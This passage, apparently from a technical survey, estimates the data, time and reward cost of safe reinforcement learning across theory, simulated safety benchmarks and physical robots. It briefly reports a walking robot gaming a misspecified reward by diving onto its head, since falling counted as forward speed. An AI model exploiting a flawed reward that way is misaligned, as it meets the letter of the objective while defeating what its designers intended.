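Knowledge about the task can make up for some of the missing data. If a robot slips with the same probability in every cell of a grid, the learner can pool its observations from all the cells. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, found that pooling cut the data SPIBB needed by a factor of more than 100 in two of five tasks. But with pooling, one wrong estimate affects many states, and in three tasks some runs fell further below the baseline than with ordinary SPIBB. A higher N reduced the problem. Engelen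 and colleagues set N to 200 or 1,000, and in a simulated taxi task the theorem still allowed a loss of about 2,895 at N = 200.

They also tried to save data with extra computation, by proving that certain actions can never be useful. A fast but rough check worked well in two tasks. An exact check was impractical because one program took six hours to check one action in one state, and another had not finished after twelve hours.

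### Improving by small steps

A learner that can collect fresh data can also guarantee improvement by changing its policy only slightly each time. *Safe Policy Iteration* notes that value estimates made under the old policy remain a good guide as long as the new policy visits similar states.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into conservative policy iteration (CPI). At each update, the learner works out a greedy policy, which usually takes the action with the highest estimated value. The new policy follows the greedy one with a small probability m and the old one otherwise. The advantage A is the average gain from taking the greedy policy's action in the states that the old policy visits. If values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then

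improvement ≥ m/(1 − γ) × (A − 2m/(1 − γ)).

The expected gain grows in proportion to m and the penalty in proportion to m², so a small enough step always helps if A is positive. The guaranteed improvement is largest at m = (1 − γ)A/4, where it equals A²/8, and falls to zero at twice that m. For γ = 0.95 and A = 0.1, the best m is 0.00125, which means the new policy follows the greedy one in only one decision out of 800. The guaranteed improvement is then also 0.00125.

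The total value can't rise by more than 1, so a learner can make at most 8/A² updates of this kind. The limit is 800 updates while A is 0.1 and 80,000 once A has fallen to 0.01. Each update also needs enough new data to detect an advantage of that size. Zanette, Cheng and Agarwal (2021) describe the same trade-off in policy optimisation generally, where small updates make learning more stable but slow, and require a lot of data.

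Kakade and Langford's full theorem is exact for a certain task with two states, so no proof can allow larger steps in every task. But the simplified formula assumes that the greedy policy's action could change the value by as much as 1 in some state. If the largest such change is only 0.2, the full theorem allows steps about five times as large. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) uses such differences by calculating the step size from the estimates at each update. If its lower bound on improvement is still rising at m = 1, the learner switches completely to the greedy policy.

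In *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, Scherrer (2014) compared CPI with a learner that switches to the greedy policy at every update. CPI's guarantee on the quality of the final policy can be arbitrarily better, but its number of updates grows as 1/ε² instead of ln(1/ε), where ε is the error in finding the greedy policy. With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.95 and the constants left out, this means about 9,500 updates instead of 92.

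Scherrer then analysed a third method, PSDP∞, which provides nearly CPI's guarantee after about 92 updates. It does so by keeping every policy it has learned and running them in sequence, which takes more memory. So a good final policy does not require CPI's slow progress. But PSDP∞ does not guarantee that each update is an improvement, and a developer may need that guarantee if the system is in use while it learns.

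### The bound for language models

In 2015, Schulman and colleagues extended this proof from mixtures to any pair of old and new policies. Their method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), maximises the gain estimated from the old policy's data within a trust region, which limits the distance between the new policy and the old one (*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, 2026). One measure of this distance is D, the largest amount of probability that the update moves from some actions to others in any one state. If the probability of one token rises from 0.30 to 0.35 and the others fall by 0.05 in total, the update moves 0.05 in that state, and D is 0.05 if no other state has a larger shift.

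The original bound discounts later rewards, but language models usually get a single reward for a finished response, with no discount. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, therefore derived a version for responses of up to T tokens, where ξ is the largest possible reward:

improvement ≥ estimated gain − 2ξT(T − 1)D².

The penalty grows with the square of the response's length because a change at one token alters the text that every later token depends on. A response of T tokens has T(T − 1)/2 pairs of an earlier and a later token, and each pair can add up to 4ξD² to the error.

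For T = 1,000 and ξ = 1, the penalty is about two million times D². Keeping the penalty to 0.01 requires a D of at most about 0.00007, so an update must move less than a hundredth of a percentage point of probability at any token.

Clipping, commonly set at a 20% rise or fall in a token's probability, permits far larger changes than the proof does. If every token's probability changed by 20%, D would be 0.1, about 1,400 times the value the proof allows. The penalty would be almost 20,000, for a reward that can't exceed 1. D can exceed 0.1 even with clipping, because clipping applies only to the tokens the model produced. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Clipping allows this because the drop is only 19%, but it moves 0.19 of the probability to other tokens.

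### From the bound to a cost

By these figures, guaranteed improvement would take 1,400 times as many updates if clipped updates used their full allowance and progress were proportional to distance. But clipping only sets a maximum, and many updates may stay far below it. The bound also assumes that the changes at all 1,000 tokens are as large as possible and that their errors all add up in the harmful direction. In training, Qi and colleagues prevented collapse with a much looser limit, blocking only updates that lowered the probability of a token in a poorly rated answer by 0.5 or more.

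Stable training is a weaker result than a proof that every update helps. A developer that uses clipping gives up that proof but avoids collecting most of the extra data it would seem to require.

Later work by Qi and colleagues also tightens the bound, but only for large updates. In their second version, the penalty is 4ξ times the average change per response, added up over its tokens. With D at 0.1 for all 1,000 tokens, this penalty is 400 instead of 20,000. To reach a penalty of 0.01, however, the average change per token would have to be 0.0000025, which is stricter than the earlier bound requires.

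Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) obtain tighter bounds in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* by tracking how the text seen so far drifts as a response grows. They measure each token's change by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also quantifies the difference between two sets of probabilities. One of their bounds grows as T to the power 1.5 instead of T². The table converts this bound into the largest D it could allow for a penalty of 0.01.

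| Tokens in a response | Largest D, older bound | Largest D, newer bound | D if every probability changes by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0007 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.00007 | 0.0003 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.000007 | 0.00006 | 0.1 |

For 1,000 tokens, the gap between proof and clipping shrinks from a factor of 1,400 to about 290. Other bounds in the same paper help more when an update changes only a few tokens. In the paper's main example, with 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, the possible error falls from 1,677 to 8.2 or 4.1, depending on the measure of distance. Even 4.1 is too large to be useful when rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the bound can guarantee an improvement only if the estimated gain is above 4.1, and no real gain can be more than 1.

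Every bound by Li and colleagues depends on the largest change in the model at any token in any context. Clipping can't guarantee a limit on this change, because it removes some of the training signal but doesn't undo earlier changes. Their method discards a whole response if the change at any of its tokens is too large. This doesn't limit the change in contexts that no sampled response reached. In training, they also used a limit 500 times looser than the one in the example.

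*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits changes strictly at early tokens, which affect more of the response, and more loosely at later ones, where changes do less damage. It also caps the total drift up to each point.

### Testing a finished candidate

A developer can also let the learner change the policy freely and test the result before release. If it is safe to run both policies, this takes little data. When each episode's total reward is between −1 and 1, about 920 episodes of each policy are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that the new policy's true advantage over the old one is no more than 0.1 below the measured advantage. SPIBB's proof requires 100 million observations partly because it has to bound the errors for every state and action at once, without data from running the new policy.

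If running the new policy is too dangerous, the developer can reweight old records. Each recorded episode counts for more if the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to produce it. High-confidence policy improvement uses these weighted records to calculate a lower limit on the new policy's reward. However, long episodes rarely match what the new policy would do. If the old policy chose evenly between two actions at each of 20 steps and the new one always picks the same one at a given step, only about one recorded episode in a million follows the new policy throughout. Laroche and colleagues note that the data needed grows exponentially with the length of the task. In their grid experiment, this method worked best with δ = 0.9, a nominal confidence of only 10%.

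Language models are easier to test because a candidate can answer prompts in private, where a bad answer harms nobody. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies a procedure from the Seldonian framework, a family of methods that must meet a stated limit on harm with high probability. The procedure divides the data into two parts, trains a candidate on one, and uses the other to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's harmfulness that holds with probability 1 − δ. It returns the model if this bound is within the permitted level, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

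By a standard statistical bound, 15,000 independent test answers are enough to measure the rate of harmful answers to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, and about 600 are enough for five points. These numbers do not depend on the size of the model or the number of possible texts, because the test covers only one finished candidate. The guarantee is narrower than a proof of improvement. It applies only to prompts like those in the test set and to kinds of harm that the grader can recognise, and it does not limit how much performance is lost.

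Most of this approach's alignment tax comes from failed candidates. Each rejection wastes a training run, and the answers set aside for testing can't be used for training. Testing repeatedly on the same set also raises the chance that a bad model passes by luck. To keep that chance at 5% over ten candidates, the developer can test each one at 99.5% confidence, which increases the test set from 15,000 answers to about 26,500. The extra testing adds little to the tax compared with nine more training runs.

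## Simulated control tasks: safe and unconstrained learners compared

The proofs cover only small tables of states, so researchers measure the alignment tax for robots by training simulated robots with and without a safety limit. In simulation, they can train without the limit, which would often be too dangerous on real hardware.

### How a safety benchmark works

Several current benchmarks build on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It puts one of three simulated robots in an arena: a point that turns and drives, a two-wheeled car, or a four-legged walker called Doggo. The robot must reach a series of goals, press buttons or push a box into place. The arena also contains hazard zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving obstacles. The simulator rearranges the arena for every episode, so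 the robot can't memorise a route.

An episode lasts 1,000 steps. At each step the learner receives a reward for progress on the task and, separately, a cost of 1 if the robot is doing something unsafe. Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average cost of 25 per episode, so the robot may be unsafe in 2.5% of steps on average. Training takes 10 million steps for the point and car robots and 100 million for Doggo. The researchers compare the reward and cost of the final policies, and the average cost over all of training.

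These benchmarks usually compare safe learners with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which ignores the cost signal and uses clipping to keep its updates small. The comparison therefore mainly measures the alignment tax of the cost limit, rather than the tax of small updates.

### Penalties, constrained updates and overrides

Lagrangian methods turn the limit into a penalty and adjust its weight, λ, during training.

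1. The learner runs its current policy and measures the average cost per episode.
2. It raises λ if the cost is above 25 and lowers λ, though never below zero, if the cost is under 25.
3. It updates the policy to increase reward − λ × cost, then starts again.

Suppose a shortcut through a hazard zone earns 2 extra points of reward and adds 10 to the cost. The shortcut gives a net gain as long as λ is below 0.2. If λ starts at zero, the robot first learns to take the shortcut and gives it up only after λ has risen far enough. The penalty therefore rises only after harm has happened. It can also rise too far, which makes the robot overcautious until λ falls again. A variant called PID-Lagrangian reduces these swings by also adjusting λ according to how fast the cost is changing.

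Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) instead calculates a new penalty at every update. It uses the latest episodes to estimate how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then makes the change with the highest predicted reward that stays inside a trust region and keeps the predicted cost at or below 25. If the current policy has a cost of 22 per episode, the update may add at most 3. In principle, every policy during training should come close to meeting the limit.

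But the predictions are approximations, and Ray and colleagues found that CPO exceeded the limit on nearly all their tasks. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested CPO on an extended version of the benchmark. Its final policy exceeded the limit on 12 of 20 navigation tasks, compared with 6 for PPO-Lagrangian.

Shields and recovery policies check each proposed action and replace it if it looks too risky. *Recovery RL* (2020) first uses recorded data to learn where violations are likely. One policy then pursues only the task, and a second takes over near danger. In simulation, this method traded off successes and violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than earlier safe learners. Because the comparison did not include an unconstrained learner, it does not measure the alignment tax.

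*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts with a fallback policy that is safe but mediocre. Before each action, its method, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking that action and then following the fallback. Suppose the robot's cost limit is 25, its cost so far is 12, and the forecast is 9 plus a margin for uncertainty. With a margin of 3, the total is 24 and the action goes ahead. With a margin of 5, the total is 26 and the fallback takes over. As the learner collects data, the margin shrinks and the fallback takes over less often.

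### How much reward the limit costs

Ray and colleagues trained both PPO and the older trust-region method TRPO with and without a Lagrangian penalty.

| Safety Gym tasks | PPO-Lagrangian's reward as a share of PPO's | TRPO-Lagrangian's reward as a share of TRPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Some hazards | 35% | 45% |
| Dense hazards | 13% | 14% |
| Point robot | 35% | 39% |
| Car | 37% | 32% |
| Doggo | 0% | 8% |
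| All 18 tasks | 24% | 30% |

In return, the penalty removed about 97% of PPO's cost above the limit. The Doggo robot learned to walk with the unconstrained algorithms but largely failed to with the constrained ones. A plausible reason is that a robot that can barely walk stumbles into hazards, so the penalty discourages it from moving before it has learned to steer.

In the tests by Ji and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian kept an average of 81% of PPO's reward when the robot had to circle inside walls, 55% when it had to run under a speed limit, and 6% when it had to press buttons among obstacles. PPO's constraint cost was at least eight times the limit on every circling task, so a very unsafe unconstrained learner does not imply a high tax. The tax seems to depend more on whether a safe way of doing the task earns nearly as much reward as an unsafe one.

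On 3 of the 26 tasks, a constrained method earned more reward than PPO while staying within the limit. The largest gain was on a task where the point robot pushes a box, and there the constrained method earned 5.3 times PPO's reward. But PPO-Lagrangian, which differs from PPO only in how it handles the constraint, did not beat PPO on any task, so some of these gains may come from using a different underlying learner.

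### Newer tests and the effect of tuning

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, ran PPO and seven constrained methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They repeated each 500-million-step run ten times. The table gives final reward as a share of PPO's. "Best safe" is the highest reward among the constrained methods that kept their average cost below 25.

| Task | Best safe, easiest level | PPO-Lagrangian, easiest level | Best safe, hardest level | PPO-Lagrangian, hardest level |
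|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot reaches goals | 94% | 94% | 218% | 27% |
| Point robot pushes a box | 100% | 41% | 82% | 12% |
| Point robot circles | 90% | 71% (cost 25.3) | 45% | 42% |
| Arm reaches a target | 86% | 49% | 61% | 9% |
| Walker steps between hazards | 111% | 109% | 39% | 19% |
| Humanoid runs under a speed limit | 45% | 45% | 35% | 33% |
| Humanoid moves under a low ceiling | 93% | 53% | 71% | 51% |
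| Six-legged robot keeps some feet raised | 99% | 92% | 1% | 0% |

On the easiest level, the best method for each task lost no more than 14% of PPO's reward on seven of the eight tasks. This understates the tax, because none of the seven methods was best on every task and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to choose. On the hardest level, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on every task but lost at least 49% of PPO's reward.

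The figure of 218% probably reflects PPO's poor performance on that task more than any benefit of safety. PPO scored 25.7 with a cost of 193, while a constrained method that failed to enforce its limit scored 52.7 with a cost of 191. Doubling PPO's reward evidently did not require safe behaviour. For the walker on the easiest level, PPO was already within the limit, so the 11% gain does not show that obeying a limit helped.

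Tuning changed the results as much as the choice of method did. With default settings, PPO-Lagrangian scored 25 on the easiest box-pushing task after 300 million steps. When Tomilin and colleagues tightened its clipping from 0.3 to 0.1, the score rose to 81 at almost the same cost. PPO scored 64.5, but it used the looser clipping and might have gained as much from the same change.

Chance also has a large effect on the scores. With three runs per task, the margin of error averaged about 40% of the score, and with five runs it was 22%. Ray and colleagues used three runs, so their averages over 18 tasks are more reliable than any single comparison.

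### How the tax changes with the limit

The tax also depends on how strict the cost limit is. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) found that changing the cost limit made little difference to reward in most of the speed-limit tasks. But when *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied a limit of 20 to every task, reward fell to near zero on the box-pushing and button tasks for all the methods it tested.

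Tomilin and colleagues tried PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Reward fell much more when they tightened the limit from 25 to 15 than it rose when they loosened it from 25 to 35. The proofs for constrained problems have a similar pattern, with the data requirement rising steeply as the slack approaches zero.

### From final scores to an overhead factor

These scores measure a performance tax, and they rarely determine the overhead factor k. If a constrained learner finishes below PPO, k at PPO's final score must be above 1 or undefined. At lower scores, k could be above or below 1. On the hardest level with the six-legged robot, no safe policy scored above 0.1 after 500 million steps, while PPO scored 15.6, so we can't get a finite k from this experiment for a target score of 10.

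The box-pushing results show how wide the uncertainty in k can be. The tuned PPO-Lagrangian passed PPO's final score of 64.5 within 300 million steps. If PPO needed all of its 500 million steps to reach that score, k is at most 0.6. If PPO reached it after 100 million steps and then levelled off, k could be as high as 3.

Comparing learning curves from different studies would be no better. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on the same running task in their own simulator and in Safety-Gymnasium. Both versions levelled off at a reward of about 3,000, but one took about 1.0 million steps and the other 1.9 million. Software differences alone could therefore produce a k of 1.9 between two studies.

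Among the constrained methods, those that learned faster tended to have more violations. P3O, which increases its penalty whenever the cost is too high, had the highest average score for early progress, 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for the PID version. It also had the most violations on nearly every task. While learning to run under a speed limit, it exceeded the permitted cost by more than 100% on average, although its final policy met the limit.

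In a simulator, a developer can take advantage of this by first training the agent without the safety limit. Tomilin and colleagues used unconstrained PPO for half the training steps, then spent the other half training the resulting policy to respect the limit. On the hardest level, this two-stage training improved the walker's results, but in the arm task all but one of the methods then exceeded the limit.

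### Meeting the limit on every trial

A robot that learns in the real world has to be safe while it is learning. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires every policy the learner tries to keep its expected cost within a set limit. The paper's method, SBSRL, learns a model of how the robot moves and uses it to test policies before the robot runs them.

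1. The learner produces several versions of the model, all consistent with the data so far.
2. It rejects any policy that would exceed a slightly tightened limit in any version.
3. Among the remaining policies, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward, provided that the policy also visits places where the model is uncertain enough to be worth exploring.
4. It runs that policy and updates the model with the new data.

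When no safe policy would teach it enough, the learner stops exploring and returns the safe policy with the highest predicted reward.

The proof of safety assumes that the developer knows a bound on the initial model's error, and that at least one policy is safe, with a margin to spare, under every model within that bound. Under these assumptions, the final policy is nearly the best of those that the learner can reach from its starting policies by a continuous path of safe ones. The learner cannot reach a better policy if every path to it passes through unsafe ones. The bound on the number of episodes grows at least as fast as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall from the best reachable policy, so halving ε at least quadruples the bound.

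The number of model versions also matters, because the proof requires at least one of them to be close to the truth. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their small experiments. By their formula, 30 versions give 95% confidence only if about one in ten is close enough, and they acknowledge that the formula can require far more versions than they used.

The SBSRL experiments covered two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. The pendulum learner started without data, while the cart learner had an initial dataset. SBSRL came close to the best reward and stayed within the safety limit in every episode. A comparator that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks. ActSafe, another comparator, used its first three or five episodes only for exploration. On the pendulum, SBSRL reached good performance sooner than ActSafe.

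For five larger tasks, including a humanoid and a racing car, SBSRL used five neural networks in place of the original model, and the proof does not cover this version. All the learners started from the same offline training, and each method had 25 runs. SBSRL stayed within the cost limit throughout and earned more reward than the safe learners it was compared with. This version builds on MBPO, which has no added caution about cost and broke the limit in some tasks.

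The closest match to an unconstrained learner is the version of SBSRL that uses only the average of the networks' cost predictions. It earned about the same reward as the more cautious version, which suggests that the extra caution carries a performance tax near zero. SBSRL simulates each step with all five networks, while MBPO picks one at random, so this part of the computation is about five times as large for SBSRL. With more than five networks, the policies stayed further below the limit but earned slightly less reward.

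Vignola and colleagues give learning curves but don't report how many steps each learner took to reach a common reward, so we can't calculate an exact k for data. Any such figure would also leave out the data collected beforehand. In the larger tasks, the policy that supplied those data may have been unsafe, in which case some of the harm was moved to an earlier stage rather than avoided.

### When pessimism raises performance

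Pessimism can raise a learner's reward when the learner has only recorded data and can't test its guesses. In the earlier junction example, the record holds 180 trips by corridor, 117 by ramp and 3 by lift. Suppose the estimated rewards for the corridor and ramp, 6 and 7, are both correct, but the three lift trips happened to earn 10 each, although the lift's true average is 4. A plain learner sends every trip by lift and earns an average of 4.

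Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated values of actions that the new policy favours and raises those of actions in the record. A weight α sets how strong this adjustment is. For a single decision, the adjustment reduces the estimated value of always taking one action by α × (1/p − 1), where p is the action's share of the record.

| α | Corridor | Ramp | Lift | Route chosen | True reward |
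|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 7 | 10 | Lift | 4 |
| 0.1 | 5.93 | 6.84 | 0.1 | Ramp | 7 |
| 5 | 2.67 | −0.82 | −485 | Corridor | 6 |

CQL chooses the ramp for any α between about 0.03 and 1.1. The plain learner would need about four more lift trips, earning 4 each, before its estimate for the lift fell below 7. The old policy takes the lift once in a hundred trips, so collecting that data would take another 400 trips. CQL finds the best route with 300 trips and the plain learner needs 700, so k is about 0.43.

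Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced CQL in 2020 and reported final rewards that were often two to five times those of earlier offline methods. Several of those methods already kept the policy close to the recorded actions, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism, but it does show that a more conservative method can get higher rewards from the same data.

Too much pessimism loses reward, as the last row of the table shows. If the learner may mix routes, a very large α makes it copy the old policy, so it learns nothing new from the record. Low estimates can also waste data if the learner later begins to act. With α at 5, it estimates the corridor's value at 2.67, although the corridor earns 6. A single lift trip that earns 4 then looks like an improvement, and the learner may switch to the worse route until further trips correct its estimates. Cal-QL, Nakamoto and colleagues'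 2023 successor to CQL, reduces this problem by keeping the estimates from falling below the value of a reference policy, such as the one that produced the record.

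## Physical robots: trials, hours and damage

A real robot that falls over has to stand up, may need a new part, and often needs a person to put it back in place, whereas a simulated one can start again at once. The number of trials is therefore a poor measure of the time and repairs that learning requires on hardware, and a safe learner that needs more trials can still finish sooner than a less cautious one.

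### Counting hours instead of trials

The time it takes to train a physical robot is roughly

total time = n × t + F × q + B × R + S.

Here n is the number of trials and t is the length of each. F is the number of falls and q is the time to get up after one. B is the number of breakages and R is the time to repair one. S is the time spent on safety beforehand, such as building a fallback controller.

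Falls slow training even when nothing breaks. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a four-legged robot called Minitaur, which took more than 12 seconds to get up after a fall, longer than a whole trial. Learning two gaits took 120,000 commands, or 40 minutes of walking at about 50 commands a second, but the training lasted an hour and a half.

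Suppose a similar robot has 10-second trials and takes 12 seconds to get up after a fall. An unconstrained learner reaches the target in 600 trials and falls in one trial out of three. A conservative learner needs 900 trials but falls in one out of fifty. One fall in fifty breaks a part, and each repair takes two hours. The conservative learner's safety measures take an hour to set up.

| Minutes spent on | Unconstrained (600 trials) | Conservative (900 trials) |
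|---|---|---|
| Trials | 100 | 150 |
| Getting up | 40 | 4 |
| Repairs (expected) | 480 | 43 |
| Safety setup | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 620 | 257 |

The overhead factor k is 1.5 for trials but 0.41 for time. Nearly all of the time saved comes from spending less time on repairs. If the robot never broke, k for time would also be about 1.5. If each repair took 20 minutes, the two learners would take equally long.

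The result also depends on setup time. A fallback controller might take an engineer 40 hours to build instead of one. The conservative learner saves about seven hours per task once the controller exists, so it would take six tasks to recover those 40 hours.

The formula doesn't count the hours a person spends watching the robot. An earlier method for Minitaur needed hundreds of human interventions in a single run, while Ha and colleagues needed none in two of their three runs and two in the third. Much of this reduction had little to do with caution. Their robot seldom left the training area because it learned to walk forward and backward in alternation, and it had a hand-designed routine for standing up.

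Counting hours is also the wrong way to measure the harm from some falls. *SafeExplorer* (2026) points out that a falling robot can injure a bystander, so it aims to make falls as rare as possible instead of trading them against reward.

### Tuning a controller without dropping the pole

A pendulum experiment comes close to measuring k on hardware. It builds on SafeOpt, a method for tuning a few settings when an engineer already knows values that work. SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses the model to choose the next one.

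Suppose a controller has one setting between 0 and 1. At 0.50, the learner is confident that the robot stays at least 20° away from falling. If this margin can't change by more than 400° per unit of the setting, every setting from 0.45 to 0.55 is safe. The learner tries 0.55, finds a margin of at least 12°, and extends the range to 0.58. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that SafeOpt, which expands its range this way, eventually covers every setting it can reach safely. But if all settings between 0.60 and 0.75 make the robot fall, SafeOpt can never discover that 0.85 works better.

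Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, cross such gaps with the help of a backup controller. Their method has three stages.

1. It runs SafeOpt from the known setting.
2. It starts the robot in different positions to learn from which of them a known setting can still save it.
3. It tries settings from the whole range and switches to a backup setting as soon as the robot gets close to a position from which it might not recover.

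GoSafe was tested on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns an arm to keep a pole upright, with two parameters to tune. SafeOpt ran for 20 trials in the starting region. GoSafe then ran another 100 trials in its second stage, and more in its third, before it found a separate region with slightly better parameter values. The pole never dropped, even when the whole procedure was repeated.

Their comparator avoids settings that look likely to fail but treats failures as harmless. It found a similarly good setting after 28 trials in one run and 18 in the other, with 10 and 7 failures respectively. GoSafe used more than 120 trials, so k was above 4.3 relative to the first run and above 6.7 relative to the second. Some of this difference is unrelated to safety, because Baumann and colleagues set the comparator to assume that performance changes more smoothly between settings, which lets it explore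 in larger steps.

GoSafe used at least 92 more trials than the first run to avoid 10 failures, and at least 102 more than the second to avoid 7. It would therefore save time only if recovering from a failure took longer than running about 9 to 15 trials. Recovery is probably quicker than that on a sturdy pendulum, but Baumann and colleagues note that the same failures would severely damage a more fragile machine.

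Most of the extra trials went into looking beyond the starting region. An engineer satisfied with the slightly worse setting could stop after SafeOpt's 20 trials, about as many as the comparator used.

### A surgical arm that must avoid obstacles

In a *Recovery RL* experiment on the da Vinci Research Kit, an expensive surgical robot with delicate arms, the unconstrained learner did worse than the safe one at the task itself. Using only camera images, the learner had to guide the tip of an arm to within 2 mm of a target without touching plastic obstacles. Each method had three training runs.

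Recovery RL achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method. The unconstrained learner made no progress from the harder of the two starting positions. Every collision ended the trial, so a learner that kept colliding rarely gathered data from beyond the obstacles. From the harder position, k is below 1 for any target that Recovery RL reached.

But Recovery RL started with data that the unconstrained learner did not use. Before training, the researchers repeatedly drove the arm towards the nearest obstacle to give the learner examples of danger. This produced 6,000 recorded steps, including 649 violations that the violation counts leave out. Whether the arm was damaged less overall depends on how gentle the staged collisions were compared with accidental ones.

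The staged data seem essential. In a simulation of a different task, the method did much worse without them, although 1,000 recorded steps worked about as well as 20,000. On the real arm, the recovery policy was inactive whenever a violation occurred, so the learner had failed to predict the danger in time.

### Learning to walk with few falls

Walking robots are a harder test, because almost any untrained policy makes them fall. Ha and colleagues limited how far Minitaur's body could tilt, to 15° forwards or backwards and 30° sideways, and enforced these limits with a penalty that adjusts during training. Minitaur learned two gaits in 1.5 hours, whereas the earlier method had needed 2 hours for one. But they attribute the faster learning to updating the policy after every step, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of the tilt limits.

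A comparison in simulation isolated the effect of the limit. The learner fell about 40 times with it and more than 100 times without it. A fixed penalty of the right size led to even fewer falls, but finding that size takes many training runs, which would be impractical on a real robot. The adjustable penalty needs no such search, and on hardware this may matter more than avoiding a few falls.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a 12.7 kg Unitree A1 robot with a recovery controller that takes over when the body tilts or moves sideways too fast. The robot learned to walk with 34% less energy and, in another task, to place its feet 41% closer together, without falling in either task. In a third task, it learned to balance on two legs in 28 minutes, with fewer than five falls.

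Yang and colleagues left most other methods out of the hardware tests because those methods couldn't complete the ten trials needed for one update without a fall. These failures show how hard it is to learn such gaits unprotected, but because the methods were left out, k wasn't measured. The share of steps in which the recovery controller was active is a rough substitute.

At the start of the narrow-gait task, takeovers accounted for 6.8% of steps. If the learner gained nothing from those steps, it would need about 1.07 times as many steps in total. With the switching rule from Recovery RL, the figure was 75.6%, which would require about four times as many. At the start of two-leg balancing, it was 82.5%, which would require nearly six times as many. These estimates are probably too high, because the learner is also penalized for each takeover and so learns to avoid them. However, *SafeExplorer*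 argues that takeovers can also bias the updates of learners that train on their own latest data, which these estimates don't account for.

The takeover rule can also be too strict. In simulation, Yang and colleagues tightened the limits on sideways movement and tilting speed in two steps. Falls dropped from 335 to 313 to 275, but reward also fell, from 1,575 to 1,525 to 677. The fall counts varied a lot between runs, so the second step may have improved safety very little while cutting reward by more than half.

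### Fast learning without a formal safety rule

In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained the same model of robot to walk from scratch in 20 minutes, with no constraint on falls and no recovery controller. The robot learned in each of five places, including a lawn, a bed of bark and a hiking trail.

| | Ha and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
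| Robot | Minitaur | Unitree A1 | Unitree A1 |
| Task | Walk forward and backward | Save energy; narrow gait; balance on two legs | Walk forward |
| What the policy controls | Target angles of the motors | Timing of steps and, in some tasks, foot placement | Target angles of the joints |
| Training time | 90 min | 45; 29; 28 min | 20 min |
| Falls or manual help | 0 to 2 manual resets per run | 0; 0; fewer than 5 falls | No fall count; a person moved the robot when needed |

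The last two columns don't support a k of about two, because the robots had different starting points and tasks. Yang and colleagues' robot could already walk using a conventional controller that worked out the motor forces, so the learner only had to adjust the gait. Smith and colleagues' robot started with random movements and had to learn the whole skill, but that skill was ordinary walking, which is much easier than balancing on two legs.

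The faster robot also had safeguards. It wore a protective shell and trained on foam when indoors. A trial ended when the robot's body tilted more than 30°, and a separate policy, trained earlier, got it back on its feet. Smith and colleagues also chose a starting posture that led to fewer failures and limited each joint to a range around that posture.

In simulation, the robot made no progress without the limits on its joints, so even a developer with no interest in safety would use them. Engineers also often smooth the commands to the motors, as Ha and colleagues did to reduce wear, but Smith and colleagues found in simulation that this protection made learning less efficient.

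Early in the project, the reward measured speed in the direction the robot's body was pointing. The robot dived onto its head, because a fast fall counted as fast forward movement. Smith and colleagues fixed this by measuring speed along the ground. Foam and joint limits can reduce the damage from a mistake like this, but they don't prevent the mistake.

### Training in simulation first

The most common way to avoid long trials and damage on a physical robot is to train the policy in a simulator, where the robot can fall safely, and then transfer it to the real robot. *Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives two reasons for doing this with ANYmal, a four-legged robot: the learning algorithms of the time needed too many trials for sophisticated hardware, and a bad policy can wreck a legged robot.

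Simulated trials run so quickly that their number hardly matters. According to Smith and colleagues, an earlier project trained an A1 controller in one day on 1.2 billion simulated steps, equal to about four and a half months of robot time. Their own robot needed 20,000 real steps, so the simulated training used 60,000 times as much data and took 72 times as long. But it produced a controller that could handle many kinds of terrain, and it put no machine at risk. Another project gave ANYmal 80 hours of simulated experience in 20 minutes by running many copies at once.

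Training in simulation avoids falls, repairs and constant supervision, but someone has to build an accurate enough simulator. Engineers can measure the real robot to set the simulator's parameters, or use real data to learn the parts they can't model well. They can also vary friction and motor strength between simulated runs so that the policy works for a range of values. Smith and colleagues object that it is hard to foresee and simulate every situation a robot may meet.

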